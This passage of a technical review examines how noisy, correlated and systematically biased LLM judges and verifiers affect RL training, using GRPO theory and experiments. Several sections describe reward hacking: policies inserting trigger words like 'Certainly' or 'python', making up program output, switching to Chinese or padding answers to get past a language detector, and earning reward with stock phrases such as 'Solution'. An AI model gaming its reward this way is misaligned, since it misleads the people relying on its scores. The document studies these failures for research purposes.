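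The next table shows how quickly the benefit of extra judges runs out.

| Judges | Effective votes, *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.6 |

The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. On RewardBench, the panel scored 92.7% and its best member 95.5%. When Kohli removed Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy on the sentence pairs rose by 1.3 points, so adding a judge could lower a panel's accuracy. But a developer needs correct labels to find the best member, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice where there are none.

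Agreement among the nine judges was also weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seemed. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of these. Kohli calculates that if their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Hard items probably don't explain all of this, though they might within a group. Kohli simulated judges that voted independently but had the same individual error patterns at each of three levels of difficulty, and predicted an accuracy of 94%. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the 22-point shortfall, or 13.5% with ten levels. This isn't decisive, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and language models may still get wrong an item that people find easy. But the judges weren't just struggling where the right label was debatable. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel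 was still worth only 2.67 votes.

### Where the shared errors come from

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and many developers train on the outputs of other models. On the sentence pairs, Kohli found little sign that judges from the same company were especially alike. The two OpenAI judges had a correlation of 0.44, as did the two from Meta, against an average of 0.39 for judges from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine were worth. On RewardBench, sharing a company made more difference, adding 0.11 to the correlation.

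These results show that using judges from several companies doesn't make them independent. They don't show why, since nobody compared the models' training data. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to the models sharing reasoning patterns as well as conclusions. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature made almost no difference.

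Shared biases are another likely cause. If most judges favor long answers, they will overrate the same long answers. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden factors that moved many judges' scores together. When judges scored academic peer reviews, one such factor correlated with review length at 0.49. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot answers, the correlation was only 0.12, so length explains at most a small part of the clustering there.

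Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of training with one company's model as judge and testing the finished policy with another's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each wrong on about 32% of Kohli's sentence pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so when one was wrong, the other was wrong too about 73% of the time. If a policy picks up the first judge's preferences, the second judge may therefore score the change as real improvement.

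### Can better aggregation recover the lost votes?

Kohli tested three alternatives to a majority vote, which treats all judges alike. The first was a standard algorithm that estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, and the second was a weighted vote that used correct labels to favour the more accurate judges. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. The third, which chose weights to minimise correlated error, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on another dataset.

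CARE reports larger gains. Zhao and colleagues assume that each judge's score reflects the answer's true quality plus hidden factors, such as length, that influence several judges at once. The method uses correlations between the judges' scores to separate links between particular judges from influences shared by the whole panel. It normally assumes that the strongest shared influence is quality and weights the judges accordingly. One version works with graded scores and another with yes-or-no or pairwise verdicts.

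With 11 to 20 small judges on 12 datasets, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote on graded scores, which is a weak baseline. The reduction was 9% against a plain average on the same dataset, and it averaged about 15% over all six datasets with graded scores. On one dataset of pairwise preferences, the two versions of CARE scored 54.3% and 69.5%, while a plain average scored 63.4%. A developer would need some correct labels to know which version to trust.

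Methods like CARE can improve on a plain average when judges share a bias to different degrees. Suppose one judge's score is quality plus *c*, where *c* is a bonus for length, and another's is quality plus 2*c*. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so the formula for effective votes counts them as one vote, but twice the first score minus the second is exactly the quality. Kohli argues that no weighting can get more than 2.2 effective votes from the panel. However, the formula describes a plain average, and the limit holds for other weightings only if all the judges share the error to the same degree. Kohli didn't run CARE on the nine judges, so it remains unclear how much it could have recovered there.

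Neither study trained a policy on a panel's scores, and CARE's main assumption would be less likely to hold during training. Across a varied dataset, quality may well be the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. But answers within a GRPO group are often about equally good, so the strongest shared influence there may be length or formatting. CARE might then treat that shared bias as quality and reward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor, but those ratings would need updating as the policy's answers change.

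Their test with empty answers suggests what a policy could exploit. The judges were given the correct answer and assessed responses containing only a stock phrase. By majority vote, the panel accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time and "Solution" 56% of the time. CARE reduced the first rate to zero but the second only to 37%, so a policy could still earn reward by writing just "Solution".

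## What does random reward noise do to training?

Few real judges make purely random errors, but researchers can add such errors to a reliable verifier's rewards at any rate they choose. Comparing the resulting policy with one trained on correct rewards shows how much errors harm training when the policy can't learn to trigger them.

### How much of the signal survives

Let FPR and FNR stand for a verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates. On average, a wrong answer earns a reward of FPR and a right one earns 1 − FNR. The difference between them is 1 − FPR − FNR, which is Youden's J, so one formula covers both cases:

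average judge reward = FPR + J × true reward.

With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong answer receives 0.2. The difference between them, 0.7, is J.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which on average is FPR + J × the group's mean true reward. The FPR term cancels, and each answer keeps

J × (true reward − mean true reward of the group).

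If three of eight answers are right, a correct verifier gives each right answer an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. The noisy verifier gives +0.44 and −0.26 on average, which is 70% as much. A single group can still push the policy in the wrong direction, but the average push over many groups is in the right direction as long as J is positive.

Gupta and Joshi point out that this scaling is exact only for rewards with the mean subtracted. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the noise changes too. A calculation with the same error rates and groups of eight shows that the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers shrinks to 69% of its noise-free size if the policy solves a prompt three times in eight, and to 58% if it solves the prompt only 5% of the time.

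False positives do more damage than false negatives on these hard prompts, where nearly every answer is wrong. With J still at 0.7, 71% of the gap remains when all the errors are false negatives, but only 55% when they are all false positives. On prompts that the policy solves 95% of the time, these two percentages swap.

### Slower, stalled or reversed learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this scaling to predict the course of a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives either a right or a wrong answer to a prompt, and *p* is the probability of the wrong one. During training, *p* changes at the rate

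d*p*/d*t* = −η × (J / σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative on the right-hand side, so its sign decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the average update is zero, and if it is negative, right answers die out. Learning is also very slow when *p* is close to 0 or 1, and a policy that never solves a prompt can't learn from it at all.

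Rad and colleagues claim that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where training ends up, provided J is positive. They estimate that at a J of 0.5, training needs about twice as many steps to reach the same point.

Researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, with unit tests as the verifier. They randomly flipped the verdict on each program at fixed rates. The table shows how many of 594 other problems the policy solved on its first attempt after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of them.

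| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. The runs ended after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind, so the claim about fate remains untested. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where longer runs would end.

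The collapse in the last row was also much faster than the theory predicts. A J of −0.1 should move the policy about a third as fast as a J of 0.3, yet the policy lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer answers, which run past the length limit and automatically get no reward. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

They also cite the smaller gain from the false-positive run at J = 0.3 as support for their theory. But the theory predicts faster progress late in training when there are no false negatives, which should have helped that run. The standard deviation explains the smaller gain better. In groups of eight, as used in the experiment, if the policy solved each prompt 12.8% of the time, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers would average 0.75 with false negatives alone and 0.60 with false positives alone.

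### When the final accuracy falls too

Rad and colleagues turned off the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With that penalty, noise can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning. The reward pulls the policy towards right answers and the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model, so training settles where the two balance. Random errors weaken only the reward's pull, so the policy settles closer to the reference model.

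*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) proves that the final success rate is then strictly lower than with correct rewards, though still above the reference model's. How much lower depends on β, the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference model solves a prompt 30% of the time, and the verifier has an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1. With β = 1, the paper's formula gives a final success rate of about 65%, compared with nearly 100% for a correct verifier. With β = 0.1, it gives nearly 100% for both verifiers. A weak penalty therefore makes the difference negligible in theory, if training runs long enough.

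Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. However, their main runs did not clip the updates, and restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points. Some of the drop may therefore come from the training setup.

### The same J, different losses

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards of whole questions and trained with Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report that with the rewards of 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Without noise, it reached 75.85%.

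Flipping 40% of rewards gives a J of only 0.2, yet the policy kept 95% of the noise-free gain. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, the policy kept 23% to 40% of the noise-free gain at a J of 0.3. J alone therefore can't predict how much of the gain will survive in a run of limited length. The starting score of 4.82% may partly explain the difference. It is so low that the model probably wasn't giving answers in the form the checker expected, and learning that form can quickly produce a large gain.

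Llama-3.1-8B did much worse, collapsing when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning. One possible reason is that the theory describes the average update, while individual updates in a real run may be far from that average. A few bad updates could leave a fragile policy with almost no right answers to reinforce. This is speculative, and it doesn't explain why Llama would be more fragile than Qwen.

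### Four patterns of error

Plesner and colleagues asked whether the pattern of random errors matters as well as their rate. They trained policies on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. Each policy wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed, much like a score on a rubric with three equally weighted criteria.

The test results for a group form a grid, with a row for each program and a column for each test. The researchers flipped results with probability *p* in four ways:

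- each result separately;
- all the results for one program together;
- the results of one test for all the programs together;
- the whole grid at once.

Under all four patterns, a single result has the same chance *p* of being wrong, so FPR and FNR both equal *p* and J is 1 − 2*p*. The average reward for a given program is therefore the same in each, and only the correlation between errors differs.

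Flipping the whole grid has a simple effect on GRPO. Each reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, so an answer that was above the group's mean is now the same distance below it. The standard deviation stays the same, and every advantage *A* becomes −*A*. This happens with probability *p*, so the average advantage is

(1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*)*A*.

At *p* = 0.1, nine groups in ten move the policy in the right direction and one moves it in the opposite direction, so the average update keeps 80% of the signal.

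The latest version of the paper describes limits to this proof. GRPO clips positive and negative updates at different points, so reversing the advantages does not always produce the exact opposite update. The optimizer also rescales each update using earlier ones. Finally, the training program gave a fixed penalty of −0.25 to any answer without a code block and never flipped it, so the policy could still learn to include a code block even at *p* = 0.5, when the test results carry no information.

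### What the patterns did in training

The next table shows how runs with 10% noise scored on 90 other problems, measured with correct tests. The score is the average reward, where 1 means every program passes every test. Each cell gives the best score during training, then the final score, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.900, 0.884 (4) | 0.905, 0.884 (3) |
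| Whole grid | 0.891, 0.883 (6) | 0.900, 0.895 (3) |
| One test for all programs | 0.893, 0.881 (2) | 0.891, 0.869 (1) |
| All tests for one program | 0.864, 0.863 (2) | 0.866, 0.835 (1) |
| Each result separately | 0.854, 0.852 (2) | 0.875, 0.864 (1) |

For both models, training went better with either kind of error that affected the whole group than with either kind that affected programs separately. With so few runs, the size of the difference is uncertain. But there is no sign that correlated errors do more harm than independent ones at the same rate, and they may well do less.

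Plesner and colleagues note that separate errors can reorder the answers in a group, while flipping the whole grid of test results can only preserve or reverse their order. Groups whose answers are all equally good may explain much of the difference. If all 16 programs fail every test, a correct verifier produces no update, and neither does flipping the whole grid, because every program then gets full marks. But if the verifier flips each program's results separately with 10% probability, at least one wrong program gets full marks in 81% of such groups, and the policy learns to imitate it.

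In groups with both right and wrong answers, it matters much less on average whether noise flips the whole group's rewards together or each reward separately. For example, if three of eight answers are right and rewards are pass-or-fail, each right answer has an advantage of 1.29 without noise. At 10% noise, its average advantage is 1.03 if the rewards flip together and 1.04 if they flip separately.

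Correlation between errors within a group, which is common in real verifiers, therefore need not hurt training by itself. The errors here were harmless partly because they were unrelated to what the answers contained and changed each time the policy returned to a problem. If the same 10% of problems always had reversed rewards, training would consistently teach the policy wrong answers to those problems.

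### How much noise the policy tolerated

The researchers tested flips of the whole grid most thoroughly, with three to six Qwen3 8B runs at each rate. This table averages two late evaluations from every run rather than using each run's best evaluation.

| Chance of a flip | J | Average late score | Difference from no noise, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
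| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so even with 30% noise the policy kept about 95% of the gain. But the intervals are wide. At 20% noise, the true loss could be almost three points or zero. At 50%, the four runs differed so much that the interval extends beyond the range of possible scores.

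Training length probably explains much of the contrast with the runs by Rad and colleagues. By the late evaluations, the policy had seen each of the 374 problems about 33 times, with new reward errors each time, so later passes had many chances to correct what a wrong reward had taught. Rad and colleagues passed through their data only twice. If random noise mainly slows learning, it should matter less in a run long enough for the policy to reach its plateau.

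Despite the title of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues say in its latest version that they have not established a safe level of noise. Their uncertainty intervals account for differences between runs on the same 90 problems, but not for the added uncertainty of using a new set of problems. In a small trial on hard science questions, scores were 0.600 without noise and 0.603 with 30% noise, but each condition had only one run and the trial used a different training algorithm.

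The same work also tested Llama 3.1 8B, with flips of the whole grid. Its best score was 0.651 at 10% noise, compared with 0.658 without noise. In both cases the score fell well below its peak later in training, so at least some of this model's instability was not caused by reward errors.

A separate set of runs varied the false positive and false negative rates independently. For each group of programs, one random draw decided whether to reject all passed tests, and another decided whether to accept all failed ones. If only one of these happened, every program got the same reward and the group produced no update, while if both happened, the advantages reversed. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so the runs can't show which kind of error is worse for learning to program.

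### Two real judges

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with a language model judge. For each test, the judge read the program and the expected output and predicted whether the program would pass. The policy's best score was 0.900 when training used the actual tests, 0.871 with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, and 0.704 with the smaller Qwen3-4B. The result for each judge comes from only one run.

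With the smaller judge, the policy's validation score peaked early and then fell to 0.652, while the judge reward kept rising. The researchers do not conclude that this was reward hacking, although it looks like it. The judge scored the training problems and unit tests scored the validation problems, so the two curves come from different problems. The researchers also did not identify a trick that the policy had learned.

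The smaller judge's overall accuracy doesn't obviously explain such a large loss. Both judges recognized over 90% of correct results. The smaller one's F1 score, which combines the share of correct results it accepted with the share of its acceptances that were correct, was between about 0.72 and 0.85. A verifier that flipped 30% of results at random would have an F1 of 0.70 if half the results should pass, and 0.79 if 80% should. Training with the whole grid flipped at that rate lowered performance by only two points. The comparison is rough, because separate errors do more harm than errors that affect a whole group, and F1 depends on the policy's own success rate. Still, it suggests that the number of errors wasn't what made the smaller judge's errors harmful.

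### Correcting the updates

If a developer knows the error rates, the formula for the average judge reward can be solved for the true reward. This is the backward correction by Cai and colleagues:

corrected reward = (judge reward − FPR) / J.

With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. The average reward is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

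This correction has no effect if it is applied before GRPO normalizes the rewards, because it shifts and scales all the rewards by the same amounts and the normalization cancels both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update. They also warn that dividing by a small J makes the updates erratic.

Their forward correction avoids that division and requires only the FNR. It gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected answers a weight of FNR − 1. In the same example, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9, which average to zero for a right answer and −0.7, or −J, for a wrong one. On average, the update only lowers the probability of wrong answers, which is enough because it raises the probability of right ones.

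To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues send a small language model a random sample of the answers that the main verifier rejected and count how many it accepts. This method assumes that any answer accepted by either the small model or the main verifier is correct. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker had no false positives on MATH-500, while an LLM verifier had a false positive rate of 33.6%. The method therefore suits rule-based checkers much better than LLM judges.

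Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every prompt and answer. Real judges' error rates vary, so the corrections adjust only for an average rate and leave some bias. Even so, Cai and colleagues report that both methods consistently beat uncorrected training on mathematics and came close to training without noise, including in tests where the error rates varied. The forward version was more stable when the noise was heavy.

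El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the error rates of real reward models from data, then apply a similar correction. Scores rise by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming compared with using the same reward models uncorrected. These are the largest gains they report, and the effect of clipping in their setup makes it harder to know how much another developer would gain.

By this arithmetic, if J is the same for every prompt, correcting for noise by dividing by J makes the average update larger, much as a higher learning rate would, but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. If training also penalizes drift from the reference model, this correction restores the balance between reward and penalty, so it can raise the final accuracy. If J varies between prompts and the developer can estimate it for each one, a correction can also restore weight to prompts where the verifier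 is less reliable. Plesner and colleagues did not test any correction, so their results don't show whether one would have helped at the noise levels their policy already tolerated.

### Gains from rewards without information

A policy can improve even when its rewards carry no information about which answers are right. *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2025), cited by Plesner and colleagues, found that Qwen models could learn mathematics from incorrect reward signals. This makes experiments with noisy judges harder to interpret, because if a policy would have improved with random rewards, its improvement with a noisy judge is little evidence that the judge is reliable.

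Clipping is one way random rewards could change a policy systematically. Plesner and colleagues show that when the rewards for whole groups flip half the time, the average clipped update is zero only while the policy stays close to the version that wrote the answers. Beyond that range, the update pulls the policy back towards that version. Random rewards can therefore favour some behaviours over others, and a model's score might rise if it already has a good but underused way of solving problems. The derivation doesn't show that this happened in the Qwen models.

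*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that the effect of spurious rewards depends on how well the model already suits the task. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B kept reasonable scores with these rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B did not improve meaningfully. Neither model improved meaningfully on difficult logic problems, but both improved on some easier reasoning tasks even with random rewards, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen or to mathematics. The paper concludes that prior ability explains the pattern better than contamination alone (the presence of test problems in the training data).

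Zhu and Kang (*Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) dispute the more optimistic reading and argue that noise does harm performance. Their labels came from the model's own wrong answers, so the errors were not random. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were in fact right, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent answer. A policy that seems to learn from wrong labels may therefore be learning partly from right ones.

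A control run with random rewards can separate these effects if it uses the same model, prompts and training program. When Lv and colleagues flipped half of the rewards, the model did not learn, which suggests that Qwen's large gain with 40% flipped came from the remaining signal. The run at J = 0 by Rad and colleagues gained only 0.6 points. The control also has to keep any reward for formatting, because the unflipped penalty for missing code in the runs by Plesner and colleagues could raise the score by itself.

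## What changes when the errors depend on the answer?

Random errors are equally likely on every wrong answer, so they don't favour any habit the policy could learn. Suppose instead that a judge accepts every right answer, but also any wrong answer with a certain feature, such as a closing claim that the result was checked. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, of which two are right, three are wrong with the feature, and three are wrong without it. The judge accepts five, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

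| Answers in the group | Advantage, correct judge | Advantage, judge that likes the feature | Average advantage, three wrong answers accepted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right | +1.73 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Three wrong, with the feature | −0.58 | +0.77 | −0.26 |
| Three wrong, without it | −0.58 | −1.29 | −0.26 |

The judge in the last column makes the same number of mistakes, but it accepts a different three of the six wrong answers each time. Wrong answers then have the same average advantage whether or not they have the feature, and training still discourages them.

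With the judge that favors the feature, answers that have it get an average advantage 1.24 higher than answers that don't. The gap between right and wrong answers is only 1.03, so the update reinforces the feature more strongly than correctness. As the feature spreads, the judge rejects fewer answers. Once every answer has it, all eight rewards are equal and learning stops, no matter how many of the answers are wrong.

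### An arithmetic task with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors of this kind to a verifier to see how they affected training. They chose the task of adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because its answers are easy to check correctly, which let them measure the true reward throughout training. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four answers to each.

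In some runs the verifier made random errors, and in others its errors followed a simple rule. The table shows the share of right answers on 500 new problems after training.

| Verifier's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
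| Rejects right answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three ways training can fall short. In a delay, the true reward lags behind that of a run with a correct verifier but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off too low. In a collapse, it eventually falls, usually to near zero. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, while systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapses.

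OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random. This may be more than a delay, since it is unknown whether more steps would have closed the gap. But even this run ended about 26 points above OLMo's runs with "Certainly" or the 10% tolerance.

In the tolerance runs, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, because the policy's wrong answers were now close enough to the right number to be accepted. The answers within almost every group then received equal rewards, as at the end of the worked example, so training plateaued.

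Part of the gain before a plateau may come from less random output rather than new skill. Untrained Qwen gets 20.6% of answers right at a temperature of 1 but 53.3% at 0.6. Training also tends to make a policy less random, which could account for much of the rise to 64.3% in the "Certainly" run.

### Why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse

Either word earned full reward, whatever number followed. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the policy opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output. For the problem above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637. GRPO reinforces whole answers, so rewarding a word also reinforced the kind of answer in which the policy tended to use it.

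To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*. If *S*ₜ is the set of sampled answers that contain the trigger, then

*C*(*t*) = (1 / |*S*ₜ|) Σ *A*\*(*y*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the answers *y*ᵢ in *S*ₜ and *A*\* is the advantage that a correct verifier would give. In the opening example, the feature appears only in wrong answers, so its conditional advantage is −0.58. If it had appeared in both right answers and one wrong one, the value would be (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) / 3 = +0.96.

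The researchers then looked for three-word phrases that untrained OLMo used in 5% to 15% of its answers. They trained about 60 policies, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing one particular phrase. Four of these runs show the range of outcomes.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | The prompt, over and over |
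| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Right answers without the phrase |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Mostly right answers with the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Mostly right answers with the phrase |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse because training reinforced the bad answers that contained them, while rare ones usually faded harmlessly. Each prompt had a group of four answers. If a phrase occurs independently in each answer, a rate of 5.9% per answer puts it in about 22% of groups, and a rate of 12.8% puts it in about 42%. In the remaining groups, the verifier was correct and the policy could learn better ways to answer before the phrase became common.

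Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus even when they were rare at first. They tended to occur in right answers, so correct verdicts helped them spread. Once they appeared in nearly every answer, the verifier stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The loss doesn't quite follow the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency, although Gupta and Joshi summarise the result that way. In the order of the table, the products are −0.017, −0.008, +0.033 and +0.011, and the final rewards are 0.02, 0.89, 0.68 and 0.72. The reward is highest when the product is near zero and falls on both sides, so it is better to consider the two factors separately.

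The rule also has exceptions. Egashira and colleagues used phrases because single words gave a less consistent pattern, and they stress that a run can collapse even if the false-positive rate starts very low. Conditional advantage describes the answers the policy writes before training, but the policy may later use the trigger differently.

### A smaller error that did more harm

A verifier that accepts numbers within 10% of 79.637 accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. Egashira and colleagues kept only the half of such a range above the right answer, or only the half below it. These one-sided verifiers accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo.

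They suggest that the one-sided range trained the policy to overestimate or underestimate. With the full range, the right number is in the middle, so a policy that can't calculate exactly should aim for it. If the right number is 79.6 and the verifier accepts only 79.6 to 87.6, the safest target is about 83.6, because a policy that aims for 79.6 will miss the range whenever its answer is slightly low. An LLM judge could have a similar fault if it accepted medical advice that was too cautious but always rejected advice that was too bold.

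This result is the clearest evidence that a lower error rate doesn't make a verifier safer, because the one-sided verifier made only mistakes that the two-sided one also made, and fewer of them.

### Rejections that the policy learned to avoid

When the verifier rejected right answers that contained the common formula marker, both policies stopped using it and finished within half a point of the runs without errors. False negatives give a policy no incentive to answer wrongly, because it still earns reward only for right answers, as long as it writes them in a form that the verifier accepts.

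In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay.

The scores for these runs overstate how good the answers would seem to a user, because the true reward checked only whether the number was right. A correct answer in Chinese to an English question lost no reward. When a judge scores open-ended answers, an odd way of avoiding rejections could itself make the answers worse.

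To avoid the verifier's errors, the policy also needs another way of answering that the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejected every answer to a certain kind of problem, no change of style would help, and the policy could learn nothing from those problems.

### How far the pattern carries over

The three outcomes also occurred across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a larger model, OLMo3-32B, so they aren't limited to very small models. But the outcome of a given error depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. Yet it collapsed with nearly every tolerance the researchers tried, and reached only a plateau with a tolerance of 0.01%.

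A trigger also did less damage when it worked only some of the time. When "python" earned the undeserved reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's true reward fell, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the word at all. This is probably because a right answer always earned reward, so once a policy could solve most problems, answering correctly earned more reward than using the trigger. A policy that rarely succeeds would gain less by abandoning the trigger.

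Two errors together can have effects that neither suggests alone. The researchers combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", and the rule against English took precedence when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, so it stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

The researchers designed all of these errors, and most were cruder than a real judge's. For example, a judge that slightly prefers lists doesn't give full marks to every answer with a list. The task was also simple, since each problem had one right number and the answers had no other quality that training could damage. The experiments show that the pattern of errors can determine how training ends, but not how likely each outcome is with a particular judge.

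### When the judge reward rises and the true reward falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had earlier found a similar decline with graded scores, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human opinion and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, and then trained policies to raise the smaller models' scores. The true reward rose at first, then fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

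They describe the true reward *R* with a formula based on *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point:

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further training reduces the gain. The curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could train further before its true reward declined. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), other researchers found the same rise and fall in Direct Preference Optimization, which uses no separate reward model.

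Random noise alone doesn't explain this curve. Suppose a score is the true reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both follow normal distributions. Among answers with a given score, the expected true reward then rises with the score at the rate

Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, half of any increase in the score is real. More noise shrinks this share but never makes it negative, so selecting for a higher score can't lower the true reward on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must come from an unusual distribution of noise or from another kind of error. They think the main cause is that the policy starts giving answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and still earns reward for a feature such as length after that feature stops improving the answers.

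Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping early. The penalty didn't raise the true reward the policy could reach at a given distance from that point, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Stopping when the true reward peaks would avoid the decline, but finding that peak requires measuring the true reward.

### Wrong answer keys

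Some systematic errors are specific to a prompt, so the policy can't spread them to other prompts by copying a feature. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes. After they removed the keys that turned out to be right, 12,769 problems remained, and on each, the verifier rewarded a particular wrong answer.

The policy earned about two and a half times as much reward with these keys as with correct ones, because the keys matched answers it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training makes the policy more confident in its old mistakes and less likely to explore alternatives. On new problems, the policy scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained with correct keys. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

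This outcome is milder than the theory of random errors suggests. The verifier never accepted a right answer, so Youden's J was below zero, where Rad and colleagues predict a collapse. But the policy did slightly better than the untrained model when it had one attempt at each new problem. This is probably because habits such as putting the answer in a box carry over to new problems, while learning a wrong answer to one problem has little effect on the next. With several attempts per problem, the policy did worse than the untrained model, which fits the idea that it explored less.

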